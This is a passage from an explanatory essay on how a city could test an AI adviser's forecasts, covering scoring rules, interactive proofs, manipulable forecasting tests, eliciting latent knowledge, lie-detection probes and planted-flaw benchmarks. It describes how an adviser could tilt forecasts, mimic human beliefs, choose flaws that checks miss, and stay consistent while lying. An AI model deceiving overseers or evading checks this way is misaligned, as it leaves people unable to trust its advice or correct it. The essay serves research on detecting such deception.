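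The city needs far fewer forecasts if it can pick out the ones where an exaggeration would favour a big construction project. If those are one in twenty, it needs only 38 of them, which it would find among about 760 forecasts. It has to sort the forecasts before it knows the outcomes, because if it tries many groupings afterwards, some group will look biased by chance.

An even bigger problem is that the early signs in one city are not independent, because they all depend on the same population, weather and economy. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.2, then 38 outcomes contain about as much information as 4.5 independent ones, since 38 ÷ (1 + 37 × 0.2) ≈ 4.5. Even an unlimited number would contain only as much information as five independent ones. To find a tilt, a city would have to pool its records with other cities that use the same adviser, preferably in other countries.

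### The results of the rejected plan

If the city builds the plant, it will never learn how well leak repair would have worked, so it can't check that part of the adviser's prediction against a result. If the adviser lied by understating leak repair's chances, scoring it only on the plan the city chose can even reward the lie.

Suppose a city is choosing between leak repair, which has a 0.55 chance of success, and doing nothing, which has a 0.10 chance. The city chooses the plan the adviser rates more likely to succeed, then gives the adviser a Brier score on the forecast for that plan. An honest adviser leads the city to repair leaks and expects a squared error of 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. An adviser that falsely rates leak repair at 0.05 but correctly rates doing nothing at 0.10 leads the city to do nothing, and expects a squared error of only 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. Because lower Brier scores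 are better, the dishonest adviser can expect a better score for steering the city to a much worse plan.

The same problem affects *decision markets*, in which traders bet on how each plan would turn out if the city chose it. The city picks the plan with the best price, and the market cancels the bets on the others. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) cites a 2010 proof by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm as a limit on this kind of scoring. They proved that if the city always takes the best-looking plan, no scoring rule that treats success and failure symmetrically, as the Brier score does, can reliably make it in the adviser's interest to steer the city to the best plan and forecast that plan honestly.

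One solution is to give the adviser a stake in the plan's success, as Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's *decision scoring rules* do. The city asks the adviser for a plan and its probability of success, *q*. It then draws a price at random between £0 and £1, and if the price is below *q*, the adviser buys a share at that price. The share pays £1 if the plan succeeds. If the true chance of success is *p*, the adviser's expected profit is *pq* − *q*²/2, which is largest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*²/2. The adviser therefore does best by recommending the plan most likely to succeed and reporting its true chance. If it reports honestly, it earns about £0.151 on average for recommending leak repair and £0.125 for desalination.

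The shares give the adviser no reason to be honest about the rejected plan. To get honest forecasts for every plan, the city has to give each one some chance of going ahead, as Yiling Chen and Ian Kash showed in 2011. For example, it could commit to a lottery that picks the better-looking plan 90% of the time and the other 10%. The city would then divide the adviser's score by the probability it had given the chosen plan, as *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) explains. The rarer choice then counts for more, and the adviser gains nothing by influencing the odds. On the honest figures, the lottery lowers the city's average chance of success by only 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.50) = 0.005, but few councils would choose a desalination plant by lottery. They could more easily use lotteries for small decisions, such as which repair method to try in each district.

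Advisers can also be made to compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes asking at least two advisers, scoring each against the others, and using the most favourable forecast any adviser gives for each plan. If one adviser understates a good plan's prospects, a rival can gain by forecasting it honestly and having the city choose it. But two copies of the same model may share an aim, in which case neither has a reason to expose the other.

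All these schemes depend on the adviser caring about its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that an expert with a stake in the decision has an incentive to misreport. In the share scheme, recommending desalination costs the adviser only about £0.026 per share, so an adviser that valued the plant more than that would still recommend it. The city could pay the adviser to be honest, but it would need some idea of how much the adviser valued the plant.

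Sometimes the city needs to know whether the AI adviser knows more than its own staff. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a long series of decisions in which one party chooses, another recommends, and an observer sees only the results of the first party's choices. The chooser and the recommender care only about looking better informed. A scoring system can identify which of them knows more if they commit to their choices at the same time, but no such system works in general if one reacts to the other's choice. The city should therefore have its staff and the AI write down their recommendations separately.

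Even then, the test can make decisions worse. With two options, choosing at random can guarantee half the benefit of the best decisions. No scoring system that identifies the better-informed party can guarantee more, because the staff would choose options to win the comparison.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A result can also mislead if people acted on the forecast. Machine-learning researchers call a forecast that changes the chance of the event it predicts a *performative prediction*. Suppose a hundred inland towns can't build desalination plants, and each asks a bank for a loan to repair its leaks. The bank offers a cheap loan if the adviser gives the repairs at least a 0.5 chance of success. The repairs have a 0.55 chance of success with a cheap loan, but only 0.35 without one, because some towns run out of money halfway.

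| Adviser's forecast | The bank's response | True chance of success | Towns that succeed | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Cheap loans | 0.55 | 55 | 0.2475 |
| 0.35 | Expensive loans | 0.35 | 35 | 0.2275 |

Both forecasts come true. If an adviser tells every town 0.35, 35 of them will succeed, and comparing its forecasts with the outcomes will reveal no fault, even though its advice made twenty more towns fail. Its Brier score is slightly better, because outcomes are easier to predict when failure is more likely. An adviser that wanted the repairs to fail for its own reasons could build an excellent record.

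The towns can prevent this by asking for two forecasts, one for repairs with a cheap loan and one for repairs without. The honest answers are 0.55 and 0.35, so the bank can see that its own decision affects the outcome. An adviser that wanted the repairs to fail would have to understate the first forecast. The bank can test that forecast by giving cheap loans to some towns chosen at random, whatever their forecasts, and checking how their repairs turn out.

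## What passing every check can prove

The tilted forecast of high demand can pass many of the city's checks, and the city learns very little from each pass. In some other problems, a few hundred random questions are enough to test a claim about more cases than anyone could list, and computer scientists have proved how much one can conclude from the answers. Comparing those problems with the water plan shows why the city's questions are weaker.

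### Testing whether a function is linear

Suppose a machine takes a string of *n* bits, each 0 or 1, and returns a single bit. Its maker claims that it computes a *linear* function, which adds up the bits in certain fixed positions and returns 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. There are about 10³⁰ possible strings of 100 bits, so nobody can try them all.

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a test in 1990 that needs only three queries. The tester picks two strings *x* and *y* at random and adds them position by position, counting 1 + 1 as 0. A linear function *f* always satisfies

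*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*).

For example, if *f* adds the first and third bits, then *f*(110) = 1, *f*(011) = 1 and *f*(101) = 0, and 1 + 1 = 0 as required.

A function is *ε-far* from linear if making it linear would mean changing at least a fraction ε of its values. The main theorem, given in lecture notes by Raskhodnikova, is that such a function fails the check on more than a fraction ε of all pairs. If the machine is 1% away from every linear function, at least one of 300 random pairs will fail with a probability of at least 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The number of pairs needed doesn't depend on the length of the strings. The tester knows how strong the check is before running it and doesn't need to know any correct answers.

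A machine that passes may still be wrong on a few strings. Moshkovitz points out in *Linearity Testing and Low Degree Testing* that a function matching a linear one on all but a fraction δ/3 of inputs passes the test with probability at least 1 − δ. A machine that is wrong about one string in a million will therefore almost always pass, even though the user may care about one of those strings.

To get round this, the user can ask about the important string *x* indirectly, by picking a random *y*, asking for *f*(*y*) and *f*(*x* + *y*), and adding the answers. If the machine departs from a linear function on at most an eighth of all strings, each answer is wrong with a probability of at most 1/8, so the sum is right at least three quarters of the time. Lecture notes from MIT show that a majority vote over repeated attempts then gives the right value almost every time. Each question on its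 own is completely random, so a machine that answers each one separately cannot work out *x*. The city cannot disguise its questions in this way, because a question about demand in 2046 reveals what the city wants to know.

The test also can't show that the machine computes the *right* linear function, because all 2ⁿ linear functions pass every time. To find the right one, the user needs some values already known to be correct. As Moshkovitz (2016) explains in *Linearity Testing*, the values at the *n* strings that contain a single 1 determine the whole function, so when *n* is 100, 100 known values determine all 10³⁰. Fewer are enough to expose a wrong linear function, because any two different linear functions differ on half of all strings. Ten known values at random strings would expose the wrong one with a probability of 1 − 1/2¹⁰, or 99.9%.

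Coherence has the same limit, since the tilted forecast passes the betting test as easily as the honest one. But the choice of anchor matters more for a forecast. A wrong linear function is wrong in half of all places, so an anchor almost anywhere is useful. The tilted forecast is wrong about demand but right about how the plant performs, so records of other plants can't expose the error.

### How one false claim leads to another

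In an ordinary proof, the reader receives a finished text. In the mid-1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs*, in which a *verifier* questions a *prover*. According to lecture notes from MIT, the verifier can also choose its questions at random, but it must accept a tiny chance of error.

The *sumcheck protocol*, which dates from 1992, is one of the most useful interactive proofs. A prover claims that a polynomial *g* in *n* variables has total *H* when we add up its values over all 2ⁿ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. The verifier can calculate *g* at any one point but can't do 2ⁿ additions. All arithmetic is modulo a prime number, so it uses a finite set of values, *F*. The protocol works like this:

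1. The prover sends a polynomial *s*₁(*X*) in one variable. It claims that this is what remains of *g* after replacing the first variable with *X* and adding up over all settings of the others.
2. The verifier checks that *s*₁(0) + *s*₁(1) = *H* and that the degree of *s*₁ is no higher than it should be.
3. The verifier picks a random value *r*₁ from *F*. The prover must now show that, with the first variable set to *r*₁, the remaining total is *s*₁(*r*₁).
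4. They repeat this for each variable. The last claim is about the single value *g*(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ), which the verifier calculates.

For example, let *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy*, modulo 101. Its values when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1 are 0, 2, 1 and 6, which add up to 9, but the prover claims 10. The correct first polynomial is 5*X* + 2. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, so sending it would expose the false claim at once. The prover has to send a false polynomial, such as 6*X* + 2.

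| Stage | What the prover claims | True value | Polynomial it sends | Verifier's random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | The total is 10 | 9 | 6*X* + 2 | 20 |
| Round 2 | The total with *x* = 20 is 21 | 1 | 82*Y* + 20 | 50 |
| End | *g*(20, 50) is 80 | 90 | | |

In round 1, the calculation gives 6 × 20 + 2 = 122, which is 21 modulo 101. This commits the prover to a second false claim, and defending it commits the prover to a third. The verifier then calculates *g*(20, 50) = 20 + 100 + 3,000 = 3,120, which is 90 modulo 101, and rejects the proof because this result doesn't match the third claim.

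The prover escapes only if a random number falls where the false polynomial and the true one agree. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree in at most *d* places, so the chance of escaping is at most *d*/|*F*| in each round and

*nd*/|*F*|

overall, where |*F*| is the number of values in *F*. In the example that is 2/101, or about 2%. Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, proves the bound by induction on the number of variables, and Garvia, Sprenger and Bootle (2025), in *The Sumcheck Protocol*, give a proof that a computer has checked. With 100 variables, a degree of 3 and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The verifier has read 100 short polynomials instead of adding up about 10³⁰ terms.

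The prover has to commit to its polynomial before it knows which value of *X* the verifier will pick. The false polynomial 6*X* + 2 agrees with the true one at *X* = 0, so a prover that knew the verifier would pick 0 could pass the check with the false one.

The polynomials matter too, because a false polynomial is wrong almost everywhere, so nearly every random number leads to another false claim. Without them, a verifier could ask for the totals of two halves of the list, follow one half at random, and keep dividing. But when a total is false, only one of its halves has to be false, so after 20 divisions the chance that the verifier is still following a false total could be as low as one in a million.

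### Why the city can't use these proofs

Interactive proofs can also cover strategy. Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, which means that two sets of problems are the same. *IP* is the set of problems for which an untrusted prover can convince a fast verifier by interaction. *PSPACE* is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Here, "fast" and "reasonable" mean that the time or memory needed grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

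PSPACE includes the question of who wins a fully specified game of bounded length if both sides play perfectly. "The first player can force a win" means that the first player has a move such that, for every reply, there is another move, and so on until the first player wins. Sums and products of polynomials can express such a statement, so someone who couldn't find one good move could still verify that a winning strategy exists. The prover might need an impossibly long time to produce its answers, but the verifier's guarantee doesn't depend on how long the prover takes.

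The city can't check a claim that desalination is the best plan for the next twenty years the way it could check a claim about a game like this. Nobody can write down complete rules for how population, prices and weather determine demand, and there is no complete scoring rule for what the city wants. As with the dual prices, a proof would cover only the rules that the adviser supplied.

False claims do force further false claims in the water plan. If 0.6 is too high for the probability of high demand, then at least one of two other figures must be wrong: the probability of high demand with rapid population growth, or the probability of high demand without it. The city can split the wrong figure again by rainfall or electricity prices. But it eventually reaches the probability of some very detailed scenario for 2046, and it can't calculate that either. The sumcheck verifier also relies on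 setting *x* to 20, although *x* originally stood for a choice between 0 and 1. The city can't do the same with a variable for whether a factory opens, because a value of 20 would have no meaning.

Estimates about the world are inexact as well. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues) extends the protocol to claims that hold only approximately. The verifier allows a tolerance δ in each round, and the risk of accepting a false claim depends on the ratio of δ to the size of the initial error. A lie is easy to catch only if it is much larger than δ. The city has to tolerate honest imprecision in its adviser's estimates, so the adviser can slant them slightly without being caught.

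### Passing a forecasting test without any knowledge

The city can eventually observe outcomes, but an adviser that knows nothing about water may still be able to pass a test based on them.

Suppose the adviser gives a probability each year that water use will rise, and the city requires the average forecast to match the share of years in which use rose. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple way to pass. The adviser keeps a running total of its forecasts minus the outcomes, counting a rise as 1 and no rise as 0. It forecasts 0.5 if the total is zero, 1 if it is negative and 0 if it is positive.

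| Year | Forecast | Did use rise? | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Yes | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | No | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | Yes | −0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | No | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | No | 0.5 |

Whatever happens, the total never gets further than 0.5 from zero, so after twenty years the average forecast is within 0.025 of the actual share. The forecasts are terrible, since three of the last five were certain and wrong, but the test doesn't detect that.

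A *calibration* test is more demanding. It requires use to rise in about 70% of the years for which the adviser said 70%, and likewise for other forecasts. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that an ignorant forecaster can pass this too. Alvaro Sandroni and others extended the result to further tests, and Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem covers every test that meets these conditions:

- The test is unlikely to fail a forecaster who gives the true probabilities, whatever those are.
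- It uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts that the forecaster actually made along the way.
- The forecaster knows the test. If the tester picks one at random, the forecaster knows the odds of each.

If a true expert is guaranteed at least a 95% chance of passing such a test, a forecaster who knows nothing can choose forecasts at random in a way that brings their own chance of passing as close to 95% as they like, however events turn out. Collecting more data doesn't prevent this.

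The proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and nature. The first condition guarantees that a forecaster who knew the probabilities nature was using to choose outcomes could pass by announcing them. A minimax theorem then shows that if the forecaster has a good reply to each of nature's strategies, it also has a single random strategy that does almost as well against all of them.

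The first condition is stricter than it looks. A city might demand a Brier score below 0.2, but the theorem doesn't cover that test, because an honest forecaster of fair coin tosses scores 0.25 and would fail. A city that uses such a test to rule out ignorant advisers will sometimes reject an honest one for saying, correctly, that nobody can predict the outcome.

### Ways round the theorem

A tester can drop the second condition and ask for a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible history. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed that this can stop ignorant forecasters from passing. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed such a test in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). The tester uses forecasts such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after" before knowing whether it will rain tomorrow.

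For twenty yearly yes-or-no outcomes, a complete theory contains 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575 forecasts, one for each possible history of earlier outcomes. No human expert would write that many, but the city could give an AI adviser any of these histories in a fresh session and ask for its forecast. The city might still have to wait a long time for a verdict. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2006) shows that an ignorant expert can maintain a false reputation for any fixed number of periods against any test that accepts the truth.

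The tester can shorten the wait by ruling out some theories at the start. For example, the 2008 theorem no longer applies if everyone knows that the probability of a rise never lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The tester can also keep the test secret, because no single strategy can pass every possible test.

Comparing experts also helps, as Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed. Each adviser's score is the product of the probabilities they gave to what happened. If one adviser states the true probabilities, the chance that a rival's product will ever be twenty times as large as that adviser's is at most one in twenty, whatever strategy the rival uses. For example, if the true probability of each event is 0.4, and one adviser says 0.4 while the other says 0.6, the first adviser's product will typically be about 22 times as large after 38 independent events.

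Comparing advisers works only if one of them is informed. *Manipulability of comparative tests* (2009) considers a tester who doesn't know whether any of them is informed. If none is, the comparison only picks out the luckier or more skilful guesser.

Limits on computation can also make it harder for an ignorant forecaster to pass a test. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that such a forecaster can pass only by solving problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. But a city can be less sure that particular calculations are beyond a more capable adviser.

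### When agreement is evidence of truth

All these results concern what a tester can prove. A city might accept less than proof and treat consistency as evidence, just as a court believes three witnesses who separately describe the same car.

Suppose three independent sources predict high demand. Each would say so with probability 0.8 if demand were going to be high and 0.3 if not. Starting from odds of 2 to 3, their agreement raises the odds to

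2/3 × (0.8/0.3)³ ≈ 12.6, a probability of 0.93.

If the second and third sources copied the first, the city has only one report and the probability is 0.64. If the sources would have predicted high demand whatever the truth was, the probability stays at 0.4. Agreement is evidence only when the sources are at least partly independent and each is individually somewhat reliable, as the philosopher Erik Olsson argued in *Against Coherence* (2005). An adviser's answers in five separate sessions all come from the same model, so they are not fully independent.

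Even with independent sources, a set of claims that fits together better isn't always more likely to be true. Olsson proved a result to this effect, as did Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). We can see the problem by comparing two reports that each make three claims. Before anyone vouches for the claims, these are the probabilities that a given number of them are false:

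| False claims | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Two | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Three | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Now a separate source asserts each claim. Let *k* be how likely a source is to assert a false claim, relative to a true one. The probability that all of report A is true becomes

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2*k* + 0.1*k*² + 0.6*k*³),

and report B's formula has the same form. With reliable sources (*k* = 0.1), A has a probability of 0.82 and B 0.86. With less reliable ones (*k* = 0.5), A has 0.33 and B 0.31. How well the claims fit together depends only on the table, which is the same in both cases. So a measure that always favours A is wrong about the reliable sources, and one that always favours B is wrong about the others.

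### Whether lies are harder to keep consistent

Consistency might be better evidence of honesty than of truth in general. An honest adviser can be mostly consistent with little extra effort, because facts don't contradict each other, while a liar has to work out everything else that would be true if the lie were. Fluri and colleagues suggested that consistency checks could detect lies, assuming that telling the truth makes it easier to be consistent. They also expect inconsistency to become a better sign of lying as models improve, because honest mistakes will become rarer.

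Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose the city thinks there is a 5% chance that its adviser is lying.

| | Today's model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an honest answer fails the check | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that a lie fails the check | 15% | 5% |
| Probability of lying after a failure | 7% | 21% |
| Probability of lying after a pass | 4.7% | 4.8% |

A failure by the better model is much stronger evidence of lying, but 95% of its lies pass. The argument also holds only if liars improve more slowly than honest advisers. If the better model's lies failed only 1% of the time, a failure would not help distinguish lies from honest advice.

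Some lies take more work than others. Madoff's lie implied options that anyone could count, while tilting the water forecast takes only two multipliers.

### An adviser that says what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how an AI could give consistent false answers without inventing a story. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose plans whose predicted pictures look good. Some plans protect the diamond, while others let a thief take it and leave the camera showing a fake. To predict the picture, the AI must in some sense represent what the thief did. So the developers add a *reporter* that answers questions about what is really happening, and train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answers.

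Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* puts the AI's understanding into human terms. A *human simulator* says what a person watching the video would believe. They give the same answers whenever people are right. If the thief fools the camera so well that nobody can tell, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator says the diamond is safe.

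A human simulator in the water plan would give whatever probability of high demand the city's engineers would reach from the same file. It would agree with the anchors because the engineers believe them, and its answers would be about as consistent as the engineers' beliefs. It needn't have an aim of its own. But the city wanted a more capable adviser to tell it things the engineers couldn't have concluded themselves, and a human simulator would never do that.

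Christiano and colleagues considered catching human simulators by comparing their answers across many situations. One sign would be a reporter that describes tampering when it is visible but denies it in a nearly identical case where it is hidden. A subtler sign they describe is a reporter that treats two events as rival explanations of something the AI had already predicted. To use invented figures, suppose a person thinks that, in a certain kind of burglary, there is a 2% chance that the defences hold and, independently, a 1% chance that the thief fakes the camera's picture. If the camera then shows the diamond in place, the person is surprised and gives a 66% chance to the defences alone, 33% to a fake alone and under 1% to both. An AI that had predicted this picture from the start would have no surprise to explain, so if its reporter's answers still show this pattern, they probably come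 from a model of human reasoning.

But a reporter could learn to remove such patterns by starting with human beliefs, working out which relationships the checks examine, and adjusting its answers until they pass. Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to do this. If there weren't, consistency alone would determine the truth, but in practice people also need other grounds for choosing between consistent stories, such as simplicity.

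It then matters whether cheating takes less computation than honesty, because developers can make training favour reporters that compute less. The checks depend on what people understand, so the work of passing them might stop growing, while an honest reporter's work keeps growing as the AI's understanding of the world becomes more complex and harder to translate. But a reporter that doesn't know which situations the testers will compare may have to prepare for an enormous number of them, and answering honestly could then take less computation. Christiano and colleagues call their case against consistency checks far from watertight, and think some check might give honesty a large advantage.

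In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two related results, assuming that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI that results will say what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such an AI, provided the method does not favor some AIs over others that perform equally well. The second result shows that this can happen, but not that it is likely. It also does not rule out looking inside the model.

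### Cross-examining models

Recent experiments combine follow-up questions with readings of a model's internal activity. *Did you lie?* (2026) takes these readings with a *probe*, a simple classifier. After a suspect answer, the researchers asked "Did you lie in the last message" and applied the probe as the model said yes or no. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) across models was 0.82. Asking about honesty or truthfulness instead gave 0.79. The researchers set the probe to flag 1% of ordinary responses. If it also flagged 1% of the honest answers in the test, it must have caught about 65% of the lies.

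*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a wider range of questions. Its thirteen categories include questions about sources, confidence and consistency, and in one category, one to three unrelated questions come before the follow-up. Another model wrote about half of the questions to fit the conversation. The dataset pairs honest and deceptive first answers with honest and deceptive follow-ups, so researchers can separate signs of the original lie from signs of a new one. *Telling FIBS* reports that probes detect sabotage, and also deception that the model never puts into words.

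An earlier experiment shows that a model's internal activity can reveal correct information missing from its answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes of the middle layers usually still recovered the correct answers. Because the false answers followed a stable rule, they could have passed a consistency check in which every prompt included "Bob".

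These experiments are encouraging about probes, but they don't measure whether lying made the models' answers less consistent or show that probes will work on every future model. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), models that deceived strategically at that time mostly stated their intention in their reasoning and struggled with complex deception without doing so, so a detector could simply read the text. It is an open question whether deception will always have some common internal mechanism. The paper gives the extreme example of a model that is just an enormous table of stored responses. Such a table could contain a consistent set of false answers, and the model would look up a false answer in exactly the same way as a true one.

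## Measuring how many flawed recommendations the checks catch

No theorem gives the strength of the city's checks, as one does for the linearity test, so a tester has to measure it by experiment. The tester collects good advice, inserts faults of a known kind and size (*planted flaws*) into some of it, runs the checks on all of it, and counts the failures. A check's *detection rate* is the share of flawed advice that fails it, which estimates the check's strength. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of good advice that fails it.

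Both rates matter, and the tester should report the detection rate separately for each kind of flaw. Suppose the city tries out the law of total probability on 200 water plans:

| Plans | Number | Fail the check | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Planted arithmetical slip | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Planted tilt | 50 | 2 | 4% |

The check catches 52 of the 100 flawed plans, but it only helps find slips, because tilted plans fail it no more often than good ones do. If the tester had planted 90 slips and 10 tilts, the same check would have caught about 90%.

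### Faults planted in software

Software engineers have used this method, called *mutation testing*, for decades. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. The engineers count how many faulty copies their tests expose. The method also works for metamorphic tests, which engineers use when nobody knows the correct output. For example, when every road in a network runs both ways, a program is faulty if swapping the start and end of a journey changes the length of the shortest route it finds.

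Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, measured how well such relations can replace knowing the right answers. They planted 4,733 faults in five Java programs. Students with no practical experience of testing received three hours of training, then had ninety minutes per program to write down relations. They produced 99 valid ones. Liu and colleagues scored a set of relations as

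(*m* − *c*) / (*k* − *c*).

Here *m* is the number of faults that the relations expose, *c* is the number that random inputs expose by crashing the program, and *k* is the number that random inputs expose when the tester can compare every output with the correct one. A score of 0 means that the relations expose no more faults than crashes do, and a score of 1 means that they expose as many as comparing every output with the correct one.

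When all the relations for a program were used, the scores ranged from 0.96 to 1.18. A score can exceed 1 because the relations generate some additional test inputs. On average, three to six relations were enough to reach 0.9. Single relations were much less dependable. Of the 99 relations, 19 reached 0.9 alone, but 14 scored below 0.1. Sets of dissimilar relations generally caught more than random sets of the same size. The relations also exposed three faults in the original programs before Liu and colleagues had planted any.

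Later results are less encouraging. *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers* (Saha and Kanewala, 2019) tested a program that classifies an item by finding the most similar items in its data. An earlier study had planted 24 faults in this kind of program, and that study's relations caught 19 (79%). Saha and Kanewala planted 709, and the same relations caught only 105 (14.8%). They think the earlier study used a narrow selection of fault types. Part of the difference from Liu and colleagues' result may arise because Saha and Kanewala counted every fault in code that their tests ran, whereas Liu's scale leaves out faults that even a comparison with the correct output would have missed.

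Relations are also much better at finding the faults they target than other faults. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on twelve small programs with five types of fault. On average, the relations caught 27.5% of the faults of the type they targeted and 6.1% of the others. This difference was smaller than the large effect that Li and colleagues had set in advance as their threshold.

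In all these studies, the tools planted faults without regard to the tests, but an adviser with its own aim can choose a flaw that the tests will miss. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to tilt a plan and the city's checks catch 900. The checks will catch a randomly chosen tilt 90% of the time, but they will never catch an adviser that can work out which 100 tilts pass and uses one of them. The detection rate for accidental faults therefore can't be used to estimate how often the checks catch deliberately chosen ones.

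How hard a planted flaw is to find depends partly on which model planted it, even when the flaw isn't designed to evade a particular check. *FLAWS* (2025) reports that errors GPT-5 inserted into machine-learning papers were generally harder to find than those Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted. A tester should therefore use the most capable model available, and should show it the checks before it chooses the flaws.

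### Errors in research papers

The tests most similar to planting flaws in advice use research papers. Testers give an AI reviewer a paper with known errors and count how many it finds.

| Benchmark | Errors | Best detection rate | False alarms from that reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT, 83 papers from ten fields | 91 real | 21.1% | 93.9% of flags matched no known error |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, 15 astrophysics papers | 177 planted | 70.6% | 2.8% of flags on clean copies were false |
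| Zubeldia and colleagues, 15 machine-learning papers | 180 planted | 81.1% | 13% of flags on clean copies were false |
| Litvak, 10 psychology papers | 100 planted | 71% | Not measured |

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, which includes only errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged in a correction or retraction. The best reviewer, OpenAI's o3, found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs in four attempts, but none of the duplicated figures. The models tested date from early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do. The higher scores in the other rows don't measure progress, because planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

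In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors at three levels of severity. A subtle error might be a wrong sign on a minor term, or a figure that differs in the second decimal place between the abstract and the main text. The strongest reviewers caught a good share of the subtle errors, 57% to 73%. But each of these errors contradicts something the reviewer could look up or recalculate, while a tilted forecast can agree with everything else in the plan.

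The false-alarm figures also need careful interpretation, because a "clean" copy is one without planted errors, and real papers have errors of their own. Skepthical, the reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built, raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper. The judges, mostly other AI models, rejected only three, so almost all the flags may have been reasonable. But a user who discarded every flagged paper would have few left.

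How a user runs a check can affect its strength as much as the choice of model. Zubeldia and colleagues ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with the same model and tools but two sets of instructions. On the astrophysics papers, it caught 28.8% of the errors when they simply asked for a referee's report and 61.0% when they gave it detailed reviewing instructions. Even with the detailed instructions, it never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have, and it caught 26.7% of the citation errors. Skepthical, which had to read the cited papers, caught 46.7%. On the machine-learning papers, requiring this reading gave no advantage, probably because that literature was already in the models' training data.

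Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found it surprisingly hard to plant flaws that would challenge AI reviewers. They easily found the first set, so he made the errors subtler and also deleted important information. Together, the reviewers caught 93 of the final 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. For example, he removed a paper's statement that it had reported all its measures and exclusions, and no reviewer asked whether the researchers had left any out. An adviser that leaves smart meters out of its study of water demand relies on the same tendency to miss omissions.

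### Models trained to give bad advice

Researchers can also train a model to give flawed advice instead of planting one flaw at a time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, including health, law and personal finance. It then trained GPT-4o on wrong answers, some obviously wrong and others subtly wrong. The trained models also began to misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The subtly wrong answers produced slightly more of this effect than the obviously wrong ones.

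That side effect would make a bad adviser easy to catch, because the city could ask it about something other than water, but the effect is easy to suppress. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 27% to 35% of the time. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six such models on an equal mixture of bad advice and ordinary conversation. Only one, trained on risky financial advice, still misbehaved significantly on other subjects, in 18% of its answers. An adviser can therefore be unreliable on one subject and look normal on the rest.

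No published experiment seems to have run consistency checks on models like these and counted how many fail. In the closest study, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) made 108 models misbehave in one of four ways, such as giving risky financial advice or agreeing with users' wrong answers, then trained them to be more consistent. Misbehaviour fell in 72% of the consistency training runs for models trained on bad advice, but in only 25% of those for sycophantic models.

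Africa and Mani suggest that this kind of training removes misbehaviour that varies with circumstances and reinforces misbehaviour that is stable. If so, bad financial advice might be unstable enough to fail a consistency check. But when they trained models on the models' own answers without selecting for consistency, misbehaviour from bad advice fell in 80% of runs, so consistency may not have been the cause. They didn't test a model that deceives in pursuit of a goal, though they expect such behaviour to be stable.

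### Flaws that current models produce by themselves

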